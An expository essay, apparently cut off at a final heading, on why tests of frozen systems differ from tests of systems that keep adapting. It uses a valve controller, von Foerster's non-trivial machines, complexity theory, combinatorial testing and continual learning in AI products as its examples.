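# Testing frozen systems and testing systems that keep adapting: determinate and indeterminate complexity

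## What does a test show, and when is a system frozen?

Testing is the usual way to find out whether a machine or computer program does what people need. Before release, engineers try the system on some inputs, compare the results with the ones they wanted, and infer how it will behave later and on inputs they never tried. This inference assumes that the system people use next month is the one the engineers tested, which is easy to overlook. The assumption is true enough for a pocket calculator, but not for a system that learns from use, as many AI products now do to some degree.

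A system has *determinate complexity* when the set of its possible behaviours is fixed before testing starts, however large that set may be. It has *indeterminate complexity* when its behaviour depends on events that have not yet happened, so nobody can list all its possible behaviours before it is used. Whether this is a difference in kind is open to argument.

### A test, and a valve to try it on

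A tester needs a specification, a statement of what the system should do in each situation, to compare the system against. *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (Firesmith and Binder, 2016) splits a test into four steps: put the system into a known starting condition, give it a known input, compare its output with the expected output, and compare its final condition with the expected one. The tester therefore needs to control the starting condition and the input, observe the results, and have an "oracle", the field's word for whatever supplies the right answer.

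The starting and final conditions matter a great deal when a system learns, because anything it learns during one test is part of its final condition, and so part of the starting condition of the next test. For a calculator, they seem like needless detail.

Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose. A system can pass the first check and fail the second because the people who write specifications leave things out.

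For example, suppose the controller for a valve on a pipe has three on/off inputs (whether the pressure is high, whether the operator's switch is on, and whether the tank downstream is full) and one on/off output, which opens or closes the valve. Its specification is to open the valve if the pressure is high, or if the switch is on and the tank is not full. The inputs can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so the whole specification fits in a table with eight rows.

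| Pressure high | Switch on | Tank full | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | closed |
| no | no | yes | closed |
| no | yes | no | open |
| no | yes | yes | closed |
| yes | no | no | open |
| yes | no | yes | open |
| yes | yes | no | open |
| yes | yes | yes | open |

An engineer who receives a sealed controller does not know which rule is inside. A rule assigns "open" or "closed" to each of the 8 cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each test of a new case eliminates half of the remaining rules. One test leaves 128 rules, and seven leave two, which differ only on the untested case. The eighth test identifies the rule with no margin of error. Together, the eight tests make up an exhaustive test, which examines every possible behaviour.

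That completes verification, but validation is still open. In the sixth row, the valve opens when the pressure is high and the tank is full, which relieves the pipe but may flood the floor. The eight perfect results don't show whether that is what the plant needs.

All of this holds as long as nothing inside the controller changes. Suppose the box also contains a counter that switches the controller to a different rule after the valve's tenth opening. Each run of the eight tests opens the valve five times, so an engineer could run the full set twice, get sixteen correct answers, and see the other rule only on the third run.

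### State, update rule and history

The sealed controller without the counter is a frozen system: its parameters, stored memory and program do not change through use, so the same input always meets the same system. In symbols:

output = f(input)

The controller with the counter needs one more term. Its output depends on the input and on its *state*, meaning everything inside the system that can affect its next output. A second equation gives the *update rule*, the fixed procedure that turns experience into a new state:

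output = f(state, input)

new state = u(state, input, output, feedback)

In the example, the state is the number of openings so far, and the update rule adds one each time the valve opens. The *history* is the sequence of inputs, outputs and feedback since a known starting point. An adapting system is one whose later behaviour changes because of what happens to it in use, as it does here. The system still follows fixed rules, f and u. Only its state changes, and the history determines how.

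*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems in nearly the same way. A system's state may include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, and the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training. In a frozen system, the state never changes after release, so it can be dropped from the equation, which leaves output = f(input) again.

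### Randomness is not adaptation

A frozen system may answer the same question differently each time, even though the probabilities behind its answers stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system that draws its output from a set of probabilities, which depends on the system's state and the input. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work this way, so getting two different answers to the same question doesn't necessarily show that the system has changed.

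A valve controller with a poor relay might open the valve on only 90% of the occasions when it should. The result can vary from one trial to the next even though the underlying rate stays the same. A hundred trials in January and another hundred in June then estimate the same rate, and the engineer may pool them. If the valve opens 90 times in January but 70 times in June, the difference is about three and a half standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand such comparisons. That is evidence that the controller or the test conditions changed.

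An engineer can just as easily mistake a deterministic system for a random one. The controller with the counter contains no randomness, yet an engineer who cannot see the counter will find that the same input sometimes opens the valve and sometimes does not. Firesmith and Binder separate actual from apparent non-determinism for this reason, and they list hidden variables among the causes.

A tester who can copy a system, including its internal state, can distinguish randomness from adaptation. The tester first gives the same input to many fresh copies made at the same moment. Any variation in their answers is due to randomness. The tester then puts the copies through different histories and gives them that input again. If the distribution of answers has shifted by more than chance would explain, the system has adapted.

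Randomness and adaptation also need different remedies. Many developers, according to Firesmith and Binder, assume that a test repeated under the same conditions will always give the same result. For random systems, Firesmith and Binder recommend statistical analysis and note that the success criterion may have to be a set of acceptable outcomes. This makes it possible to test a noisy frozen system, but it doesn't help with adaptation. A thousand repetitions in January measure the system's state at that time very precisely, but the state may have changed by June.

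### Four levels of adaptation

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish frozen AI systems from three levels of "continual learning", the field's term for learning after release.

At the frozen level, nothing carries over from one query to the next, and the probabilities of the possible answers to a given query are the same for every user on every date.

The next level is learning within one session. A language model produces each word from the text in its "context window", which in a conversation includes the earlier turns. If a user mentions a nut allergy at the start, the model should suggest different recipes at the end. The effect disappears when the session closes, so a tester can always return to a known starting condition by opening a new one. However, a long session can still put the model in a state that no short test reached.

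The third kind of learning uses stored memory. The system writes information to a store outside the model and reads it back in later sessions, while the weights stay the same. Such stores are already common. Samuel Knoche describes several in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*: chatbots that summarise past conversations into a user profile and load it at the start of each new conversation, instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems that fetch relevant passages from an external collection and add them to the prompt.

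At the last level, experience changes the parameters themselves, and the changes persist. Pacchiardi and colleagues also place agents that modify their own architecture at this level.

The boundaries between these levels are not perfectly sharp. A single product can combine several levels, and a retrieval system that keeps updating its own index falls somewhere between stored memory and changed parameters. Stored memory and parameter changes can also be separate for each user or pooled across all users. If they are separate, one release becomes as many different systems as there are users, and there is no longer a single deployed system to test.

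### Versioned systems

AI products change over time, but the models inside them have mostly been frozen. Fazl Barez describes the usual process in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). A company trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and releases it. It may then collect feedback from users, train a new version on that feedback, evaluate the new version and release that. Each version learns only before its release, not while people are using it.

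This is a versioned system, meaning that it changes only in separate steps and the developer can test each frozen version before release. It falls between frozen and adapting systems. Over several years it does change through use, since users' feedback shapes later versions, but a test result applies until the next version replaces the one tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from their levels, along with one-off retraining that a user starts deliberately, because neither is continuous or autonomous.

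A versioned system differs from an adapting one in that people can examine its new state before anyone depends on it. The size of the change doesn't matter, since a new version may differ enormously from the old and an adapting system may hardly change in a year. Barez points out that continuous updating leaves no natural point at which a new version begins, whether after a million interactions or ten million. He also concedes that outsiders know little about how often companies update the models they host. Someone who tests such a model over the internet generally has to trust that it is frozen.

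### Does memory count?

The hard case is stored memory. A chatbot that recalls last month's conversation has the same weights it had last month. Is it frozen?

Barez argued in January 2026 that memory is not a form of continual learning. In his view, a model that recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file is looking something up, and its computational structure doesn't change. He thought the distinction mattered in practice because someone can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove harmful patterns from a model's weights.

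By May, Pacchiardi and colleagues were counting memory as a full level of continual learning, and so was Barez, a co-author of the paper. The blog post and the paper therefore differ mainly because they address different questions, not because two groups disagree. Barez's post is about what has been altered in the model and whether anyone can undo it. The paper is about whether each answer still has the same probability when the system gets the same query later.

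Barez's position has a formal defence. If the stored memory counts as part of the input, the same memory and the same query always give the same probabilities, so the model is frozen. This is correct, but it helps a tester very little, because before release nobody has the memory that a particular user will have built up in six months. A tester who runs every test with an empty store has covered only one value of the memory, whether we call it state or input.

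There is also direct evidence that behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) paired frozen models with an external memory that turned each episode of work into short written rules, based on verdicts of success or failure or on users' corrections. Results started at the same level with and without the memory, then rose with it as the rules accumulated and stayed flat without it. Each of the two models tested, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better than its own no-memory baseline when it used the memory built by the other, so what the systems had learned was evidently stored in the written rules.

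Not every store amounts to learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the gain must survive delay and interference, remain open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to tasks beyond the remembered episodes. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, similarly asks whether a system working on the tenth problem in a series has been helped by any of the first nine. These are good standards for claiming that a system improves, but they are too strict for claiming that it changes, since a store full of bad notes would fail all of them and still alter what the system does next.

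Steven Byrnes makes a more ambitious case for updating the weights in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He considers a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not go on to make progress in the subject, because each concept builds on others and, with unchanged weights, the model must make sense of them all afresh for every word it writes. A commenter replied that the model's stored intermediate calculations could do the same job as updated weights, and that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own later use, though the commenter granted that current models are bad at this. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

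Even if he is right, his conclusion is about how far memory alone can take a system from its tested state. A limit on that distance would be useful to know, because it would make the system easier to vouch for, but it would not make the system frozen.

A broader classification can keep what was right in Barez's original point. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on the safety of such systems, counts memory files as early forms of continual learning. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, classifies updates by whether people can read them and how far they can move the system from the version that evaluators saw. Written notes tend to do well on both counts, because people can inspect them and remove them if the system strays too far.

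By the definitions used here, a system whose stored memory changes through use is an adapting system, even if its weights never change. Written memory is easier to repair than weights, mainly because individual lessons are easier to remove. A developer who has kept a copy of the original weights can also return to the tested state, but this discards everything learned since. Nobody can yet reliably remove one bad lesson from weights and keep the rest. With written notes, a developer can often do this by deleting a line, unless the system has already written other notes based on it.

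## What separates a complicated system from a complex one?

The distinction between frozen and adapting systems resembles an older one between merely complicated and complex systems, which scientists, sociologists and management consultants have drawn since the 1940s. They mostly wanted to know whether people can understand a whole from its parts. The question of whether a system stays the same over time came up only later.

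### Where the distinction came from

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, opened the discussion with *Science and Complexity* (1948), where he observed that problems do not always get harder as the number of variables grows. Classical mechanics can predict the motion of one billiard ball and, with some effort, two or three, but ten or fifteen are too many in practice. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem gets easier again, because we can use statistics to calculate how often a ball collides on average. Weaver called this *disorganised complexity*, and the averages work because the balls move without coordination. He placed *organised complexity* between these cases, where a moderate number of factors all affect one another, so neither a few equations nor an average is enough. His examples include the price of wheat and the hour at which an evening primrose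 opens.

Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computing, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that we can understand most organised systems because they divide into parts that affect each other only weakly. He called such systems *nearly decomposable*. His example was a building with well-insulated outer walls, poorer insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within one room even out quickly, while the rooms take much longer. Over an hour, an engineer can study one room and ignore the rest. Over several days, the engineer needs only the average temperature of each of the other rooms. Nearly decomposable systems are easier to test because testers can check the parts separately and then check the few connections between them.

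The sociologist Charles Perrow studied what happens when parts that were treated as separate turn out to interact. *Normal Accidents* (1984) opens with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Someone had left two valves closed after maintenance, so backup water could not reach the steam generators. A repair tag hid one of the indicators that would have revealed this. Then a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut. The plant had defences against each failure on its own, but nobody had planned for the combination. Perrow concluded that we should expect accidents wherever parts interact in unplanned ways and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Nothing at Three Mile Island was learning from experience, so a system does not have to adapt to produce nasty surprises.

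Paul Cilliers, a South African philosopher who had trained as an engineer, drew the best-known version of the distinction in *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998). A jumbo jet is complicated because it has an enormous number of parts, but a complete account of them fully describes the jet. A brain is complex because its behaviour depends on how its parts interact with each other and with their surroundings, and those interactions keep changing. Cilliers also says that a complex system has a history, meaning that its past helps to produce its present behaviour, which brings him close to the idea of an adapting system. The match isn't perfect, since he counts computers as complicated but recommends neural networks, which usually run on computers, as models of complexity. The label evidently depends on which description of the machine one uses.

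Managers are more likely to know the distinction from Cynefin, a framework that Dave Snowden began developing at IBM around 1999. In *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (2007), Snowden and Mary Boone sort situations by how cause relates to effect. In simple situations, everybody can see the relation, and people should follow established practice. In complicated ones, an expert can find it by analysis, as a mechanic can take a Ferrari apart and put it back together. In complex ones, such as a rainforest, people see it only in retrospect, so they should try small experiments whose failure would do little harm. In chaotic ones, no stable relation exists, and someone has to act first to restore order. A fifth category is for people who do not yet know which of the other four kinds of situation they are in.

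Cynefin's advice to experiment on a small scale and watch what happens is sensible for a system that learns in use. But the framework is little help in deciding whether a given system belongs in the complex domain. Snowden and Cynthia Kurtz wrote in *The New Dynamics of Strategy* (2003) that they intended it to make sense of situations, not to classify them.

### Emergence

Cilliers connects the novelty of complex systems with *emergence*. A property is emergent if the whole has it and no part does. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway although every car in it moves forwards. Simon took a modest view of emergence, in which the parts and their laws determine what the whole does, but working it out from them is hard. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a feature as weakly emergent if it follows from the rules of the parts and the outside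 conditions, but can be derived from them only by simulating the system step by step. *Strong* emergence is the claim that some properties of the whole do not follow from the parts even in principle. David Chalmers, in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), finds only one clear case of it, consciousness.

Weak emergence is common in systems whose rules never change. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, small patterns called gliders move across the board, although they are not part of the rules. The same starting grid produces the same gliders every time. AI researchers use "emergent" in yet another way. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Such an ability may surprise developers when they first test a new model, but it doesn't change once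 they have frozen the model. Emergence makes behaviour hard to predict, which is a different problem from behaviour that changes after the test.

The labels "determinate" and "indeterminate" complexity mark whether a system has that second problem. They are not established terms, and readers are unlikely to find them used this way in the literature on complexity. The closest published equivalent is a pair of imaginary machines.

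### A machine that changes its own rule

Both machines come from Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. His *trivial machine* applies one rule that never changes. *Lethology* (von Foerster, 1997) gives an example in which the inputs and outputs are the letters A to D and the rule reverses their order, so that A gives D and B gives C. Someone who does not know the rule needs four tests, one per letter, and the four resulting pairs describe the machine completely. This is a frozen system without randomness, like the valve controller before anyone added the counter.

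His *non-trivial machine* has several such rules and another rule for switching among them. The table gives his example, with the rules renumbered 1 to 4. Each cell shows the output letter, then the rule the machine uses next.

| Input | Using rule 1 | Using rule 2 | Using rule 3 | Using rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, then 1 | C, then 2 | D, then 3 | D, then 4 |
| B | C, then 2 | D, then 3 | A, then 4 | C, then 1 |
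| C | D, then 3 | A, then 4 | B, then 1 | B, then 2 |
| D | A, then 4 | B, then 1 | C, then 2 | A, then 3 |

Suppose the machine is using rule 1 and someone types B. The machine outputs C and moves to rule 2. Typing B again gives D and a move to rule 3, and a third B gives A. Starting again from rule 1, typing A, B, C, D twice gives B, C, A, A the first time and D, A, B, B the second. None of this is random. The column in use is the machine's state, the letters in the cells make up the output function f, and the numbers make up the update rule u. In *Molecular Ethology* (1970), von Foerster had written, using z for the state, that "whenever z changes, the machine becomes a different trivial machine."

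The builder of a trivial or non-trivial machine determines how it will respond to any sequence of inputs, so von Foerster called both "synthetically" determined. They differ in how hard they are to analyse, which means working out the machine's table from its behaviour without having built it. This is easy for the trivial machine. Von Foerster called the non-trivial machine "analytically undeterminable" and, because its outputs depend on its past, unpredictable.

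### How many machines are there?

He argues mainly by counting possible tables. A table with S rules and X possible inputs has S × X cells, and each cell can hold any of Y outputs, so there are Y^(S×X) ways to fill in the outputs. With four input letters and four output letters, this number grows quickly as S increases.

| Rules the machine can switch among | Ways to fill in the answers |
|---|---|
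| 1 (the trivial machine) | 4⁴ = 256 |
| 4 | 4¹⁶ = 4,294,967,296 |
| 24 (every rule that gives each letter a different output) | 4⁹⁶ ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 256 (every rule there is) | 4¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁶¹⁶ |

A computer that checks a million machines a second would finish the four-rule case in about 72 minutes. With 24 rules, it would need far longer than the age of the universe. Von Foerster calls such problems "transcomputational", which he translates as "it can't be done!"

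These counts are too low because they cover the letters in the cells but leave out the numbers, which determine where the machine goes next. With both included, the four-rule case has 16¹⁶ tables, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the same computer would need about 585,000 years. *Molecular Ethology* counts both. One of its cases has three on/off inputs and one on/off output, the same as the valve controller. With a fixed rule there are 256 possibilities, as before. If the controller can switch among all 256 rules, there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ ways to set its outputs and 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ ways to set its switching. The second number has nearly five thousand digits.

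Von Foerster adds that more than 256 internal states would be redundant, since any extra state would have to reuse a rule that another state already has. The controller with the counter shows that this is wrong, because two states can share a rule and still lead to different behavior later. It follows the same rule after three openings as after nine, but only after nine does the next opening switch it to a new rule. A designer can also make the counter as long as they like, so the number of possible machines has no upper limit.

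The machine is hard to identify because its state is hidden, not because there are so many candidate machines. Von Foerster imagines a computer that checks the candidates one at a time, but this isn't necessary. Eight tests were enough to pick out one valve rule from 256. Similarly, a tester who could put the four-rule machine into any state, and see which state it moved to, would need only sixteen tests, one for each cell of the table. Even with 256 rules, 1,024 tests would be enough. But when the state is hidden, every test may change it, and the tester can neither see the new state nor restore the old one.

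That obstacle arises in practice. Von Foerster's colleague Ross Ashby built such a machine. In a recollection reproduced on the blog *Anecdotes* (2013), Stuart Umpleby describes it as an aluminium box with two switches and two lights, and says that pressing one of the switches changed its internal configuration. According to Umpleby, Ashby spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out what the box was doing. In von Foerster's version, in *How Recursive is Communication?* (1993), graduate students sat up all night over it, and in the morning Ashby told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. For the four inputs, four outputs and four states that von Foerster mentions, the full count is about 10¹⁹. His number is probably an exaggeration, but it is plausible that the students spent a fruitless night on the box.

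However, observers can sometimes work out what a machine is doing despite its hidden state. Fischer (2014) argues that the Enigma, the cipher machine that German forces used in the Second World War, has the same form as a non-trivial machine. Its rotors turned as the operator typed, so the same letter usually came out differently the next time. The army's version had more than 10²⁰ settings, but Polish and British codebreakers read its messages. They had worked out its structure and could guess parts of many messages, which let them dismiss most settings without trying them. Von Foerster's counts apply to an observer without such clues.

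Non-trivial machines can also be predictable. Von Foerster also fed each output of his machine back in as the next input. Starting from A under rule 1, it soon repeats C, A, D, A, D for ever, and it ends up doing the same from C under rule 4. He left his audience to find out whether it has any other endings. It has none, because all sixteen combinations of letter and rule lead into that cycle. An observer who has watched for long enough can therefore predict the next letter without knowing the table, but cannot recover the table from the cycle, because other tables would produce it too. *How Recursive is Communication?* illustrates this with a calculator. If we keep pressing the square-root key, any positive number ends up at 1, but repeated fourth roots or tenth roots get there as well, so we cannot tell from the final 1 which root was used.

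### Why there might be no list

People who claim that nobody can list a system's behaviours in advance may mean different things, and they sometimes switch between meanings without noticing.

They may mean that the list is too long to work through. A frozen system can easily have such a list if it accepts enough different inputs, and more time or computing power would help, at least in principle. This is easy to confuse with impossibility in principle, and von Foerster moves from one to the other within a few lines. He argues from the counts that identifying the machine would take too long, then says the problem is "in principle unsolvable", citing a textbook on finite-state machines. Whether that second claim is true depends on what the observer may assume about the number of states. In the 1993 lecture he says openly that he will not demonstrate that the problem is unsolvable in principle,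 only that all the time in the universe would be too little, but he still concludes that our ignorance is "fundamental".

Alternatively, the list may exist and be short enough, but the observer lacks the information to write it. Someone with a sealed valve controller who doesn't know about the counter has this problem. A blueprint would help them, but more time might not. Perrow defines complex interactions partly in this sense, by what operators can see and understand, but then treats complexity as a feature of the plant that makes accidents inevitable. Some of the complexity surely is in the plant. But at Three Mile Island, the light for the relief valve showed only that a signal to close had been sent. After the accident, the American regulator required plants to indicate the valve's actual position, which made them easier to understand but no simpler.

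A much stranger possibility, which Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman argue for in *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012), is that there is no fixed list. A physicist begins by fixing a space of possibilities, such as all the positions and speeds that some particles can have, and then asks which path the system will take through it. They argue that biology has no such starting point, because evolution keeps producing new functions, and new functions change what there is to describe. One of their examples is the swim bladder, which helps a fish hold its depth and which they trace to the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders exist, a worm or a bacterium can evolve to live in them. Nobody could have listed "lives in swim bladders" as an option before there were any. On their view, we cannot even assign probabilities here, whereas we can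 with coin tosses because we know every possible sequence in advance.

This argument also moves from "nobody could have stated this in advance" to "no law determined it", but the first claim may be true even if the second is false. A critic can say that the atoms in the fish and the worm always had a fixed set of possible arrangements, and that evolution only made new descriptions of those arrangements useful. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman hold that biology is about organisms and functions, not arrangements of atoms, so the set of possibilities relevant to biology did change. This is a good answer to the question of what biologists can explain, but it does not show that no law determined the outcome.

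We probably do not need the biologists' radical claim to explain adapting AI systems. A chatbot with a memory writes its text from a fixed set of characters, and anyone who knew its f and u could in principle give the probabilities of its answers after any history. So its missing list seems to reflect missing information, though of an unusual kind, because the memories do not exist before release.

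### Is complexity only in the eye of the observer?

One might object that "complex" just means "I don't understand it". If so, complexity comes in degrees and varies from person to person, so it is no basis for sorting systems into kinds. Von Foerster (1984), in *Disorder/Order*, came close to saying this. He measured the complexity of an arrangement by the number of steps a computer needs to produce it, and its order by how short its description can be, and pointed out that both measures depend on the language used. The digits 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 look random until one spells them out in English and notices that they are in alphabetical order. He concluded that order and disorder are our inventions, and that chance and necessity reflect our abilities, not nature's.

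The example only works because the sequence is so short. In the mathematical theory of description length, which Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed in the 1960s, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation program. That amount can determine whether a ten-digit sequence counts as ordered or disordered, but it hardly matters for a billion digits. Cilliers takes a similar middle position. He grants that an aquarium is simple as a decoration and complex as a living system, but he denies that complexity depends only on how we choose to describe something.

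For frozen and adapting systems, a more direct reply is to remove the ignorance and see what is left. If one engineer has the full blueprint of the plain valve controller and another has the full blueprint of the controller with the counter, both know everything about how their box works. The first can say what the valve will do next June for each of the eight inputs, but the second can say only what it will do if it has opened fewer than ten times by then, and what it will do otherwise. Further study of the box will not supply the number of openings, because that depends on what happens in the plant.

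This is also ignorance, about the plant rather than the controller, but no test of the controller can reduce it, whatever the observer's skill or choice of language. A stronger objection is that systems adapt to different degrees. One controller may change its rule after ten openings and another after ten million. One chatbot's memory may affect nearly every answer, while another's affects only the greeting. A test from January could therefore be nearly worthless by June for some adapting systems and almost as good as new for others.

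## What can testing establish about a frozen system?

Eight tests settled every question about how the valve controller would behave. A frozen system has a fixed list of behaviours, so in principle engineers could test any merely complicated machine, such as Cilliers's jumbo jet, just as completely. But the list soon becomes too long for anyone to work through, and engineers then have to accept less than an exhaustive test.

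### How fast the cases multiply

A modern computer usually stores a whole number in 64 bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A program that only adds two such numbers therefore takes 128 bits of input, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs. The table shows how long a computer would need to try every case at a billion tests a second.

| Inputs | Cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three on/off switches | 2³ = 8 | 8 billionths of a second |
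| One 32-bit number | 2³² ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 4 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

The last figure is nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. A million computers working together would still need about 800,000 times the age of the universe to check addition.

Even extensive testing can therefore miss rare faults. In 1993 Intel began selling the Pentium, a processor with five entries missing from a table it used for division. Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would give a wrong result. A tester who tried a billion random divisions would have had about a 90% chance of finding no errors.

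Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, generalises this arithmetic. Suppose it takes C bits to specify the conditions a system faces and A bits to specify its response. There are then 2^C possible conditions, and a complete description of the system's behaviour takes A × 2^C bits. For the valve, C is 3 and A is 1, which gives 8 bits, one for each row of its table. Bar-Yam also considers a person who reads a short passage and responds to it. At roughly one bit per letter, a 200-letter passage makes C equal to 200, and the description would need about as many bits as there are atoms in a thousand suns.

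The formula assumes that the tester cannot look inside the system and knows nothing about how its responses to different conditions are related. A correct answer to 2 + 2 is then no evidence that the system will answer 2 + 3 correctly. Engineers usually know more than this. The simplest circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers is a chain of 64 small adders, each with three on/off inputs: one digit from each number and a carry from its neighbour. If a tester can reach each small adder separately, 8 × 64 = 512 tests cover them all, leaving only the connections to check. Bar-Yam describes chip makers adopting this approach after bugs turned up in several Intel processors in the 1990s. It works for systems that are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, but Bar-Yam warns that not all systems are.

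Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022), in *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, reach a similar result by counting sensors. A washing machine that detects only whether the load is light or heavy, and whether the water is fairly clean or dirty, faces four cases. A machine with 20 such sensors faces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases if it is tightly coupled, meaning that the right action depends on all the readings together. In a loosely coupled system, each sensor contributes separately, so the tester can check each sensor's two readings on their own, and 40 tests are enough. But the tester can rely on those 40 tests only if they already know that the sensors don't interact, which the tests can't establish.

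For a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, Haug and colleagues calculate about 10²⁸⁸⁵⁴ possible cases. They allow each pixel 256 × 3 = 768 values, but three colours with 256 levels each give 256³, or nearly 17 million, so the correct figure is about 10⁷²²⁴⁷. They point out that almost all of these pictures are meaningless static. Nobody knows how to list the tiny fraction that a camera might take.

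A tester can also leave relevant factors off the list. If room temperature matters to the washing machine, and it can be cold, medium or hot, the number of cases triples. Haug and colleagues give a more serious example from 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, so testing every combination on the designers' list would have missed this case too.

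### Paths through a program

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, count the paths through a program instead of its inputs. A 1,000-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines has 100 branches, and so up to 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ paths. Testing them all at one path per second would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. Large scientific simulations often have 100,000 lines.

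The estimate assumes that every combination of branches can occur. In many programs, the outcome of one branch determines the outcome of a later one, so some combinations are impossible. Even testing every path would not be exhaustive. For example, a program that divides 1 by x − 7 has a single path and works for every number except 7.

Symons and Horner also argue that no method can verify all software. Alan Turing proved part of this in 1936, when he showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. They add that any specification that includes ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many models, meaning mathematical structures in which its axioms are true. If an engineer had to check the program against each model, the job would never end. One reply, which they discuss, is that most of these models are not what anyone means by "arithmetic".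 A more damaging reply is that one finite deduction from the axioms holds in every model, so a proof doesn't have to check them one by one.

A result about all possible software doesn't rule out success with particular programs. Symons and Horner report that engineers have used model checking, an automated method of comparing a system with its specification, on hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. That is far more than the 2¹²⁸ cases nobody could test one by one. The method can succeed because it handles huge sets of states together. So complicated systems can be tested exhaustively if they are small or divide into small parts. For the rest, engineers have three substitutes.

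### Covering every combination of a few factors

The first substitute is to test all combinations of a few factors at a time. Between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many conditions had to coincide for a program to fail. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. These two conditions trigger the fault whatever the other settings are, so a set of tests that includes every pair of values will expose it.

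Most of the failures researchers examined involved only one or two factors. Tests of every pair of settings would have revealed all but three of 109 software failures in recalled medical devices, and none of the failures required more than four conditions. In a web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40% of failures, and a pair of values caused another 30%. NIST (2016) reported that neither its researchers nor anyone else had found a failure that involved more than six factors.

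Testing every pair of settings takes far fewer tests than testing every combination. A factory system with 20 controls, each with ten settings, has 10²⁰ combinations but only 19,000 pairs of settings, because there are 190 ways to choose two controls and 100 ways to set them. Each test covers 190 pairs at once, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. Engineers can do it with fewer than 200, and they call such a set of tests a *covering array*.

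Four tests form a covering array for pairs in the valve controller:

| Pressure high | Switch on | Tank full | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | closed |
| no | yes | yes | closed |
| yes | no | yes | open |
| yes | yes | no | open |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But a controller that ignores the operator's switch and opens only when the pressure is high would still pass all four tests. The switch makes a difference only when it is on, the pressure is not high and the tank is not full, and none of the four tests includes that combination of three factors.

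For this reason NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. In several studies, such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, and NIST calls them "effectively exhaustive", adding "within reason!" The caution is justified because the limit of six is a pattern in known failures, and people are unlikely to have come across a failure that needs nine conditions to coincide. The tester also has to choose a few values to represent each continuous quantity. In the altitude example, a tester who tried volumes of 3, 5 and 10 would miss the fault.

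Applying the method to AI requires some changes. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, use it to look for gaps in a model's training and test data. Their example describes an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl by whether each has hair, bears live young and lives in the ocean or the woods. The four animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of these features. A model trained on them would have no example of hair without live birth, as in a platypus, or of ocean life without live birth, as in a penguin.

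For photographs, testers use facts about each picture, such as the season or the time of day, in place of individual pixels. In one experiment that Lanus and Freeman describe, researchers trained a model to recognise aircraft in pictures of Southern California, and it did worse on pictures of Northern California. A model trained on the northern pictures did not lose accuracy on the southern ones. The northern pictures covered 10% more of the pairs of features in the southern pictures than the reverse, which would explain the difference.

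This helps to show where a model faces unfamiliar inputs, but covering all the pairs is weaker evidence about a neural network than about an ordinary program. The NIST figures come from hand-written software, in which a condition usually involves only one or two variables. A neural network combines thousands of inputs in every answer, so there is no comparable reason to expect its failures to depend on six factors at most.

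### Proving something about every input at once

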